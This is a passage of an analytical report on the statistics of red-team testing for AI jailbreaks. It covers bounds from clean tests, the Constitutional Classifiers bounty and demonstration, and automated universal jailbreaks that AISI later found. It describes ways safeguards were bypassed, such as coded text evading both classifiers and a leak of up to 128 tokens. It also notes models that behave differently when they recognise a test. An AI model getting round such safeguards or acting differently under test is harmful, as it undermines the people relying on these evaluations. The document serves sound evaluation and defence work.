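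Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. They restrict it to more than 30 patients. The rule gives 30% for ten patients, where the exact bound is 26%, and 10% for 30 patients, where the exact bound is 9.5%.

Kaur applies the same formula to AI benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

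Zero failures in a 520-prompt test does not rule out failure rates that would matter a great deal in a product with millions of users. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would get through the test without a failure 59% of the time (0.999^520). Kaur calls this probability false certification. Reducing it below 5% takes 2,995 trials at that failure rate, and 29,956 if the model fails once in 10,000.

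### What the 95% refers to

The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no failures. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, because calculating that chance requires a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

The choice of prior matters even when the tester tries to choose a neutral one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have been observed. After 520 trials without a failure, a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives an expected failure rate of 0.19%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.10% from the same data, about half the rate.

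The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Drug regulators tell companies to use 3/n when assigning a frequency category to a side effect that appeared only after the trials ended, which can make it look more common than it is. A red team that used upper bounds to set priorities would make a similar mistake. The bound is about 3% for a domain with no failures in 100 trials and 0.03% for one with no failures in 10,000, but only because the second domain was tested more.

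Published bounds for the same result can differ slightly. For zero failures in 100 trials, the exact one-sided 95% bound is 3.0%. Timm and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a common type of two-sided interval, which give an upper limit of 3.7%. The two-sided limit is higher because a 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, instead of 5% at the upper end alone.

How testers select results matters more. If a developer finds a failure, patches it and reruns the same prompts until none fails, the last run is clean because the developer fixed the failures on those prompts. The rule of three then can't bound the failure rate on other prompts. Reporting only the best domain has a similar effect. If a model had a failure rate of 0.57% in each of 20 domains, and testers sent 520 prompts in each, about one domain would show no failures by chance.

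### Applying the bound to FAR.AI's tests

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,000 random variants. The 95% upper bound on the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks is therefore 0.3% for each model. At that rate, a pool of more than 100 million variants could still contain about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The figure of 300,000 is rough because FAR.AI sampled the core strategies evenly, so the 0.3% applies to an equally weighted average across strategies. If one strategy allows many more valid combinations than the others, it makes up a larger share of the pool than of the sample. The bound for any single strategy is also much weaker, since even if none of its roughly 43 tested variants is a universal jailbreak, up to 6.7% of all its variants could be.

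The formula doesn't apply to a hand-picked set, so it would be a mistake to add the 500 expert variants and claim a bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%.

The bound also assumes that FAR.AI would have recognised every universal jailbreak in its sample. If the graders and screening stages together caught only 80% of them, the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.37% (0.3/0.8). The right correction is uncertain because the graders' error rate on the strongest jailbreaks is uncertain.

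The same clean results from FAR.AI's test are very strong evidence for a weaker claim, that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break with this kind of attack than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random search found that 1.8% of variants were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the rate were the same for Claude Fable 5, the chance of finding none in 1,000 variants would be about 1 in 77 million.

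### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound does not say how much a reader should change their mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, that the model has some worrying failure rate, or that it has half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

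Suppose a reader thinks that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 trials is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one, a ratio of 0.073. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so the reader's probability for the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%.

The same test provides little evidence about much rarer failures. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result has a 59% chance at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one. A clean result therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

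Kaur calculates how many clean trials each kind of claim would require, and the numbers follow correctly from the formulas:

| What the clean result should achieve | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards the lower rate twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance at this failure rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
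| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Getting equally strong evidence against a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a failure, the odds that the true failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than zero fall by more than a factor of ten, but the odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than zero fall by less than a factor of two.

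The required shift in the odds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur's decision rule divides the harm of releasing an unsafe model by the harm of a needless delay, then multiplies the result by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as harmful as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the test must shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials at a rate of 1 in 100. If the prior odds are one to nine, 478 trials are enough.

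The inputs to these calculations are assumptions. Nobody knows the true failure rates in most categories, and Kaur's choice to compare each rate with half of itself strongly affects the results. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate takes 138 trials, but it would take only 77 if the alternative were a tenth of 1 in 100, and 687 if it were nine-tenths. The formula is most useful for choosing a sample size once testers have specified which two rates they want to distinguish.

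Kaur also assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. For failure rates below about 1 in 72,000, even zero failures in 100,000 trials would shift the odds by less than a factor of two, so Kaur concludes that testers should rely on other kinds of evidence for rates that low. The exact cut-off depends on a guess about testing budgets. Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt averaged about 220,000 messages per model, although these were far from independent.

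Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model, roughly twelve times the 299 needed to make it unlikely that a model failing 1% of the time is wrongly certified. If two models both show no failures, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, the test gives no basis for ranking them.

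### One failure against a clean result

Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 trials, the two are equally strong when the worrying failure rate is about 1 in 750. At higher rates the clean result is stronger, and at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale.

Kaur's factor of 1.4 compares two results that are both evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. In 520 trials, a tester should expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Seeing exactly one failure therefore shifts the odds toward the lower rate about sevenfold, and seeing none shifts them about fourteenfold.

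In 520 trials, a single failure is evidence against the model only if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 375. If that rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, the failure carries less evidence than a clean result would. At rarer rates it carries more, and at 1 in 10,000 it carries about 26 times as much.

The analysis above concerns how often a model fails. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak is usually asking whether anybody can get a particular harmful answer out of the model at all. One reproduced failure nearly settles that question, because the only doubt left is whether the finding was a mistake. A clean result is weak evidence if the failure could be very rare, however many trials it includes. The cases where a clean result outweighs a failure are therefore of little comfort in a search for a universal jailbreak.

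### When trials resemble each other

Benchmark authors often write a few dozen templates and produce many prompts from each. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template, so each extra prompt adds less information than an independent trial would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

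Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 25 prompts each, and the correlation between outcomes within a template, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. If none of them produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.0%, compared with 0.6% if all 500 were independent. If ρ were 1, the benchmark would be equivalent to 20 independent trials and the bound would be 14%.

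Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula for a bound is only a rough method, because the design effect describes variance rather than the chance of seeing zero failures. It is better to model the failure rate as varying between templates, using the beta-binomial distribution. For the example above, this gives a bound of about 1.2%. The rough method correctly raises the bound, but by too much.

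Testers also can't estimate ρ, which measures how strongly results cluster, from a test in which every result is a refusal, because the results don't vary. They would have to estimate it from a weaker model on which some attacks succeed, and assume that the same value applies to the model they are testing.

Repeated sampling causes the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were bad. Readers can use the card to estimate a failure rate per prompt of 0.33% to 3.09%, but they can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

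For the random variants, FAR.AI sampled at random within each core strategy, so the 0.3% bound on the pool needs no design effect, even though many of the variants share techniques. For conclusions about core strategies that are not on FAR.AI's list, the test has 23 trials instead of 1,000. Even if the 23 were a random sample of all the strategies that attackers might use, which they are not, up to 12% of strategies could still defeat the safeguards under the same amount of testing.

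### From the test to real use

A bound applies only to the kind of prompts the testers used. Suppose a model always refuses harmful requests in English and always answers them in another language. If testers use only English prompts, a million clean trials would give an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate, even though the model would fail every time an attacker used the other language.

Kaur shows that this is a general problem. For any test that finds no failures, we can imagine a set of failures that hardly ever come up in the test but make up nearly all of real use. Without some premise connecting the test to real use, the result places no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

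One such premise is that no kind of request is more than, say, ten times as common in real use as in the test. A bound of 0.57% on the test would then imply a bound of 5.7% in deployment. The premise might be reasonable for ordinary users if the developer has sampled its own traffic, but it is not reasonable for attackers, who look for requests that testers missed and send them repeatedly.

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations to see how closely the benchmarks resemble real use. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries.

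That gap is less serious than it may seem, because most real queries are harmless and a benchmark of harmful requests is supposed to differ from them. The useful comparison would be with messages from people trying to misuse a model, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over expanding the existing benchmarks.

Even a benchmark that resembles real attacks can mislead if the developer has trained the model on similar prompts. The model may have learned to refuse certain wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur therefore recommends rewording the test prompts and holding back whole families of attacks, then comparing results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

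### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers have proposed ways to measure rare failures with far fewer trials than ordinary sampling needs. Ordinary sampling takes about 10 million trials to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within roughly 10%, and about 100 billion for a rate of 1 in a billion.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it fails much more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model has a one in a million chance of producing a particular bad output, and the altered copy has a one in ten chance. Each time the copy produces that output, the researchers count it as 1/100,000 of a failure, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the copy produces it in 10% of samples, the estimate for the original model is 0.1 × 1/100,000,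 or one in a million.

Creating a good copy is the hard part. Yang and colleagues train it with a score that rewards progress towards the failure and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They adjust the penalty during training. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns to produce the failure in only one or two ways, and the estimate misses the others. If it is too strong, the copy almost never fails.

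The researchers tested the method on 319 rare events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most of the events were simple, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, so that the true probability could be calculated another way. For words with a probability of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in a 50-token text, about 1,100 samples from the altered copy were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with about 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even counting the compute used to train the copy, ordinary sampling would have needed about 950 times as much compute.

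The method saved much less compute on more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, it used one-eleventh as much compute as ordinary sampling for the rarest combination in the test. For the most common combination, it used almost 150 times as much, because training the copy took a lot of compute and the event was not very rare.

The models were also small, with about 120 million parameters in GPT-2 Small and 2.6 billion in Gemma-2. A word appearing in a text is a far simpler event than a model giving useful help with a weapon, which could happen in many different ways. The method works only if the score covers all the important ones. If it misses some failures, the estimate will be too low, and the error may not be visible in the samples.

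The method also estimates how often the model's random sampling leads to a failure for a fixed prompt. A developer could use it to measure how often one known attack works, but not to learn whether a different attack would work better. Outside testers could rarely use it, because it requires access to the model's weights.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare failure into more common steps. If a tenth of conversations come somewhat close to a jailbreak, a tenth of those come closer still, and so on for five steps, the probability of a jailbreak is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Estimating each step from 20,000 samples takes about 100,000 samples in total, instead of 10 million.

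Wang and colleagues measure how close a conversation is to a jailbreak by comparing the internal activations it produces in a safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, with those produced by known jailbreaks and harmless conversations. They then estimate the failure rate for a whole population of users, assuming that a chosen fraction are attackers. This assumption makes the link between test and deployment explicit, and anyone who disagrees with the fraction can change it.

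When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error may be much larger. The method also needs labelled examples of jailbreaks and data to calibrate it for the population being studied. A team that has found no jailbreaks of its own model would have to use examples from other models and assume that jailbreaks of its own would look similar.

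### Testing a long task in pieces

Some harmful projects require an AI agent to complete several steps in order. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what testers can conclude if they start the agent at each step separately and it always fails.

Their main example uses data from Phuong and colleagues, who in 2024 tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. The testers prepared a starting point for each milestone and ran each model ten times from each one. All 40 runs of each model failed.

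If the 40 runs had instead been attempts at the whole task, the upper bound at the 97.5% confidence level that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use would be an 8.8% chance of success. Testing the milestones separately gives a much smaller upper bound, because the agent has to pass all four. In the worst case compatible with the data, its chance at each milestone is 8.8%, so its chance of passing all four is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

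A real agent might try many times, and its overall chance of finishing the task depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a milestone as one attempt, and ask how many attempts the agent can make before that chance could exceed 1%.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The researchers prove that its chance of succeeding stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts, and a more precise computer-assisted proof raises the number of attempts to 185.

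If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only ten attempts, because it needs any four successes rather than four in a row. With an 8.8% chance of success each time, the probability of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same 40 clean runs can therefore support a claim about 185 attempts or about ten, and readers can't tell which unless the report states what happens after a failure.

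These guarantees also assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than its chance from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, which could fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts or reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers prepared. The guarantees also do not cover an agent that finds a route around a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

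Hidden common causes are a particular danger when assuming that results are independent. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones 10% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. But if it passes each milestone in the same 10% of cases, because in those cases it has some advantage that helps with both, it passes both 10% of the time.

The same objection applies to a developer that tests its safeguards one layer at a time and multiplies the results. If 1% of attacks get past the input classifier and 1% get past the output classifier, as many as 1 in 100 could get past both, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying gives. This is because some attacks, such as those written in a code that neither classifier can read, would get past both.

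## What a failed search says about a determined attacker

When testers draw attacks at random from a pool, bounds for independent trials give an upper limit on how often the safeguard fails against attacks from that pool. A determined attacker instead uses the system's response to each attempt to improve the next one. The attacker needs only one success, and other people can then copy the jailbreak without searching for their own.

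An average over attempts can hide how much a single jailbreak gives an attacker. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and found one universal jailbreak, according to Sharma and colleagues. Anybody with a copy of that jailbreak could have got detailed answers to all eight test questions, so a rate of one in 300,000 would overstate the protection.

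Developers therefore often argue from the search itself: skilled people looked hard for a jailbreak and found nothing, so the safeguard is robust. The argument has four premises:

- The search would probably have found a serious flaw if there was one.
- Real attackers have no better methods, time or access than the testers had.
- The system that the public uses is the one that the testers attacked.
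- The grader would have recognised a working jailbreak.

### One campaign is one trial

An expert who sends a hundred messages to a model, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial because, as Kaur points out, the messages are neither independent nor identically distributed. If the expert starts from a mistaken idea about how the safeguard works, all hundred may fail because of it. A second trial has to start from scratch, without notes from the first, using a different person or, for an automated attack, a different random seed. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the statistics in their own favour.

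One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. The amount depends on the chance that a campaign of this kind breaks a weak system (q₁) and the chance that it breaks a strong one (q₀). Kaur measures the evidence from n failed campaigns in bits, each of which halves the odds that the system is weak:

evidence in bits = n × log₂((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

Suppose a procedure breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. It fails on 10% of weak systems and 90% of strong ones, so a failed search is nine times as likely if the system is strong. This gives 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) of evidence that the system is strong. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no model failures to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

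If the same procedure also breaks 85% of strong systems, its failures mean very little.

| Weak systems broken | Strong systems broken | Evidence from one failed campaign | Probability that the system is weak, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | None | 50% |

If a red team breaks weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 85% of the time, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence that a system is strong. That is less than one failed campaign provides when the rates are 90% and 10%. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, so they do not describe any real red team. But they show why a high success rate is not enough to make a team's failures informative. If a team breaks nearly every system, weak or strong, a failure may be due to the system's strength or just to chance.

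Under this formula, one failed campaign can multiply the odds that a system is strong by at most 1/(1 − q₁), whatever the value of q₀. That limit is 10 if campaigns break 90% of weak systems and 2 if they break half.

### Measuring the power of a search

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same attack procedure on a positive control, a system known to be breakable. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure breaks them. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much evidence of robustness a failed search provides.

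A few controls give only a rough estimate. If a team breaks nine out of ten, its success rate on such systems is probably between 55% and nearly 100%. At 55%, one failed campaign could do little more than halve the odds that the system is weak. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires systems already known to be strong. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which errs toward claiming too little.

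The control also has to be about as hard to break as the system being tested. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in effect served as positive controls for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same attacks produced many universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini, so the attacks and graders clearly work. But attacks that succeed on weakly defended models may still miss jailbreaks that are harder to find. A better control would be a well-defended model with a known universal jailbreak that is hard to find. If FAR.AI's attacks failed on that model too, their failure on Fable 5 would be much weaker evidence that Fable 5 is robust.

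Kaur notes that if the target model behaves differently when it recognises a test, any control that measures the success rate on the reference model will overstate the power of the search.

### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers illustrate these problems over more than a year of searching. They began with a two-month bounty programme in 2024–25, run through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applications, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

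Participants had to find one jailbreak that got a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000. The researchers told them how the defence was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. In an estimated 4,720 hours, no reported jailbreak obtained all ten answers, even in half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

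The prototype that the red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers. A filter that refuses so much will also block many jailbreaks, so the failed search is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would resist attack.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged a response. They did not count it, because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is reasonable for a claim about classifiers, but a criminal who found the same error in a deployed system could still exploit it.

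Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Participants found many of these partial jailbreaks. When only half the detail was required, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four succeeded on the hardest. When full detail was required, the best participant got six of the ten questions answered by combining several reports, which a real attacker could also do.

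### The public demonstration

Anthropic then revised the classifiers so that they raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attacks from 86% against the unguarded model to less than 5%. No single technique for altering the prompts got all ten test questions answered, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks.

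On 3 February 2025, Anthropic put a revised system online for a week and challenged the public to break it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. They considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

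| | Bounty | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Feedback on answers | One resubmission | Automated grader, available throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

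If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second clean result. The cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 may also have made a difference, because Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

The revised system was probably weaker than the prototype, since it refused much less, but the two results would not be surprising even if the systems had been equally strong. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3% per person. At that rate, 183 people working separately would find none about 58% of the time. Counting hours instead of people, one success in 3,700 hours implies a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

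Counting people also shows how little the bounty had ruled out. With no successes among 183 people, the upper confidence bound is 1.6% per person. At that rate, another 339 people would find five or six universal jailbreaks on average. (The 339 seem to include only those who passed the first level, so the true success rate per person may have been lower.)

### The successor systems

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published results for four more systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Participants again tried to get eight questions answered with one jailbreak. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

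| System | Model it protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | Four |
| Exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | One |
| Two-stage system, in which a cheap classifier refers suspicious cases to a better one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
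| Production system, which also reads the model's activations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Participants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the older design took an average of 27 hours to find. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The two-stage system is the clearest example of a failed search that missed universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in full detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

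Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and it had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. But it also faced the fewest queries, at 198,000. The older design can serve as a positive control, because the same kind of programme found four universal jailbreaks in it. If the production system were no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and the programme would still have about a 32% chance of finding none.

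The high-risk vulnerabilities are slightly better evidence of improvement. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations are rough, because they treat queries as interchangeable and because the programme's questions and rewards changed over time.

Other attackers soon did better. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard of its bounty programme. That May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that the same attack got at least 92% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier,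 with little loss of capability. The three models tested included Sonnet 4.5, which the production system had been built to protect.

### Real attackers, deployments and graders

These later breaks count against the premise that real attackers have no better methods than the testers. Bounty participants bring varied ideas, but few will spend months building an automated attack for a $15,000 prize. They may also stop early. In the first bounty, an answer qualified for the reward if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to look for a jailbreak that gave full answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

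In other ways, the testers' task was easier than a criminal's would be. Participants could learn from the demonstration's automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while somebody trying to make a weapon might find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and trained the classifiers on their attacks.

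AISI's automated attack had similar advantages. AISI's researchers spent months developing it, used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and needed about 660,000 queries to break Constitutional Classifiers. On ordinary accounts, that many flagged messages would probably have led to a ban. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The classifiers may well be adequate against those attackers, and a bug bounty in which nobody succeeds is decent evidence of that. It is much weaker evidence that the classifiers would stop a government or a wealthy criminal group.

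The deployed system may be weaker or stronger than the one tested. Anthropic's first bounty tested a stricter filter than any customer would have tolerated, while its demonstration lacked the monitoring and rapid repairs that a live service could have. Developers also keep changing their systems after a test, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against AISI's attack. A failed search is therefore evidence about one version at one time. Repeating a sample of the old attacks on a new version would show only whether old gaps have reopened.

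Grading errors affected few outcomes in the demonstration. The automated grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most participants reran it. Sharma and colleagues found that fixing these errors would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and they regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short.

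With a less accurate grader, requiring every answer to pass could hide a real universal jailbreak. If a grader missed 10% of harmful answers, independently of each other, a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions would pass only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Requiring at least eight passes out of ten would raise that to 93%. Contest organisers who want a strict definition of "universal" therefore need a very accurate grader or a person to reread the near misses.

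### AISI's unbroken record

Successful searches may seem safer to rely on than failed ones, which can be hard to interpret. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, covering models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, it wrote that it had still jailbroken every model it tested.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of how likely the next system is to break too. If all n systems so far have broken, and every underlying break rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92% after ten systems and 95% after twenty. AISI does not say how many systems' safeguards it has attacked, so either figure could be too high or too low.

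The rule also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones. Defences are improving, but so are attacks. Davies, of AISI's red team, said in December 2025 that the team had found more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and that a solution to dedicated adversaries was still a long way off. The record is better evidence about AISI's next test than about whether the same could be done by somebody less skilled, without special accounts or help from the company.

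Jailbreak searches have changed more in how long they take than in whether they succeed. AISI measured a fortyfold increase in search time between two models. Another increase of that size would raise the time from seven hours to 280, or seven working weeks.

FAR.AI's times in 2026 were of about that order. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that finding a universal jailbreak took his team on the order of weeks, and that with enough effort, one could still be found for all these models. FAR.AI and AISI are different teams with different methods, so their times do not form a trend. But Gleave's account suggests that AISI's finding still held for the leading developers in mid-2026, even though FAR.AI's published test of their newest models was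 clean.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) likewise call current safeguards "not robust" because researchers consistently find ways around them. Fable 5 was reportedly jailbroken in June 2026, the month before FAR.AI tested it.

### Is defence catching up?

FAR.AI's clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can be read as a sign that defence is catching up. Gleave researched how to fool machine-learning systems for a decade and argued for most of that time that attackers had the advantage. Gleave now agrees that defence is catching up, and thinks defenders can win on the specific problem of stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation.

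The argument rests on a difference between chatbots and older targets such as image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by causing one wrong decision. An attacker who wants long, detailed help with a weapon needs the model to understand the request and keep helping for thousands of words without triggering any of the monitors on its input, reasoning or output. Gleave acknowledges that layers of defense tend to fail together, so a fifth adds less protection than a second, but considers two strong and different layers hard to get past.

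Some of the improvement comes from refusing more. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched to a weaker model. Restricting harmless questions along with dangerous ones makes biology easier to defend, much as the 44% refusal rate helped Anthropic's prototype. Developers can't easily do the same in cybersecurity, where harmful requests look like the programming work that customers pay for.

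The less optimistic reading is that Timm and colleagues left out the attacks most likely to work, adaptive ones such as AISI's. The omission looks serious because, in early 2025, Anthropic's automated tests of Constitutional Classifiers also found no single technique that got every question answered, but people who could adapt their attacks found one within a week.

The evidence fits both readings, and Gleave seems to hold something like both. To find out what a skilled team could do in a month, testers would need to run several separate adaptive campaigns against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and run the same campaigns against well-defended models that have known jailbreaks. They would also need to publish how long each campaign took, including those that failed.

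Even a successful campaign may be worth less to an attacker than it used to be. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the leading models to zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, which take a lot of work to find and lose their value once somebody notices and fixes them. If an expert spends three weeks finding a jailbreak and the developer blocks it after two days of heavy use, selling it to thousands of people would make little money. But an attacker who needs only twenty answers could get them in an afternoon, perhaps before anybody notices.

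## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Two jailbreaks can count equally in a test report even when one is far more dangerous than the other. One may get a model to give an answer that anybody could find with a search engine, while the other gives attackers an ability that no other tool offers.

Stricter safeguards can increase the number of jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers have a wide safety margin, so they block many harmless requests, and getting one of these answered counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which only get answers to requests in the safety margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones.

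### The Fable 5 episode

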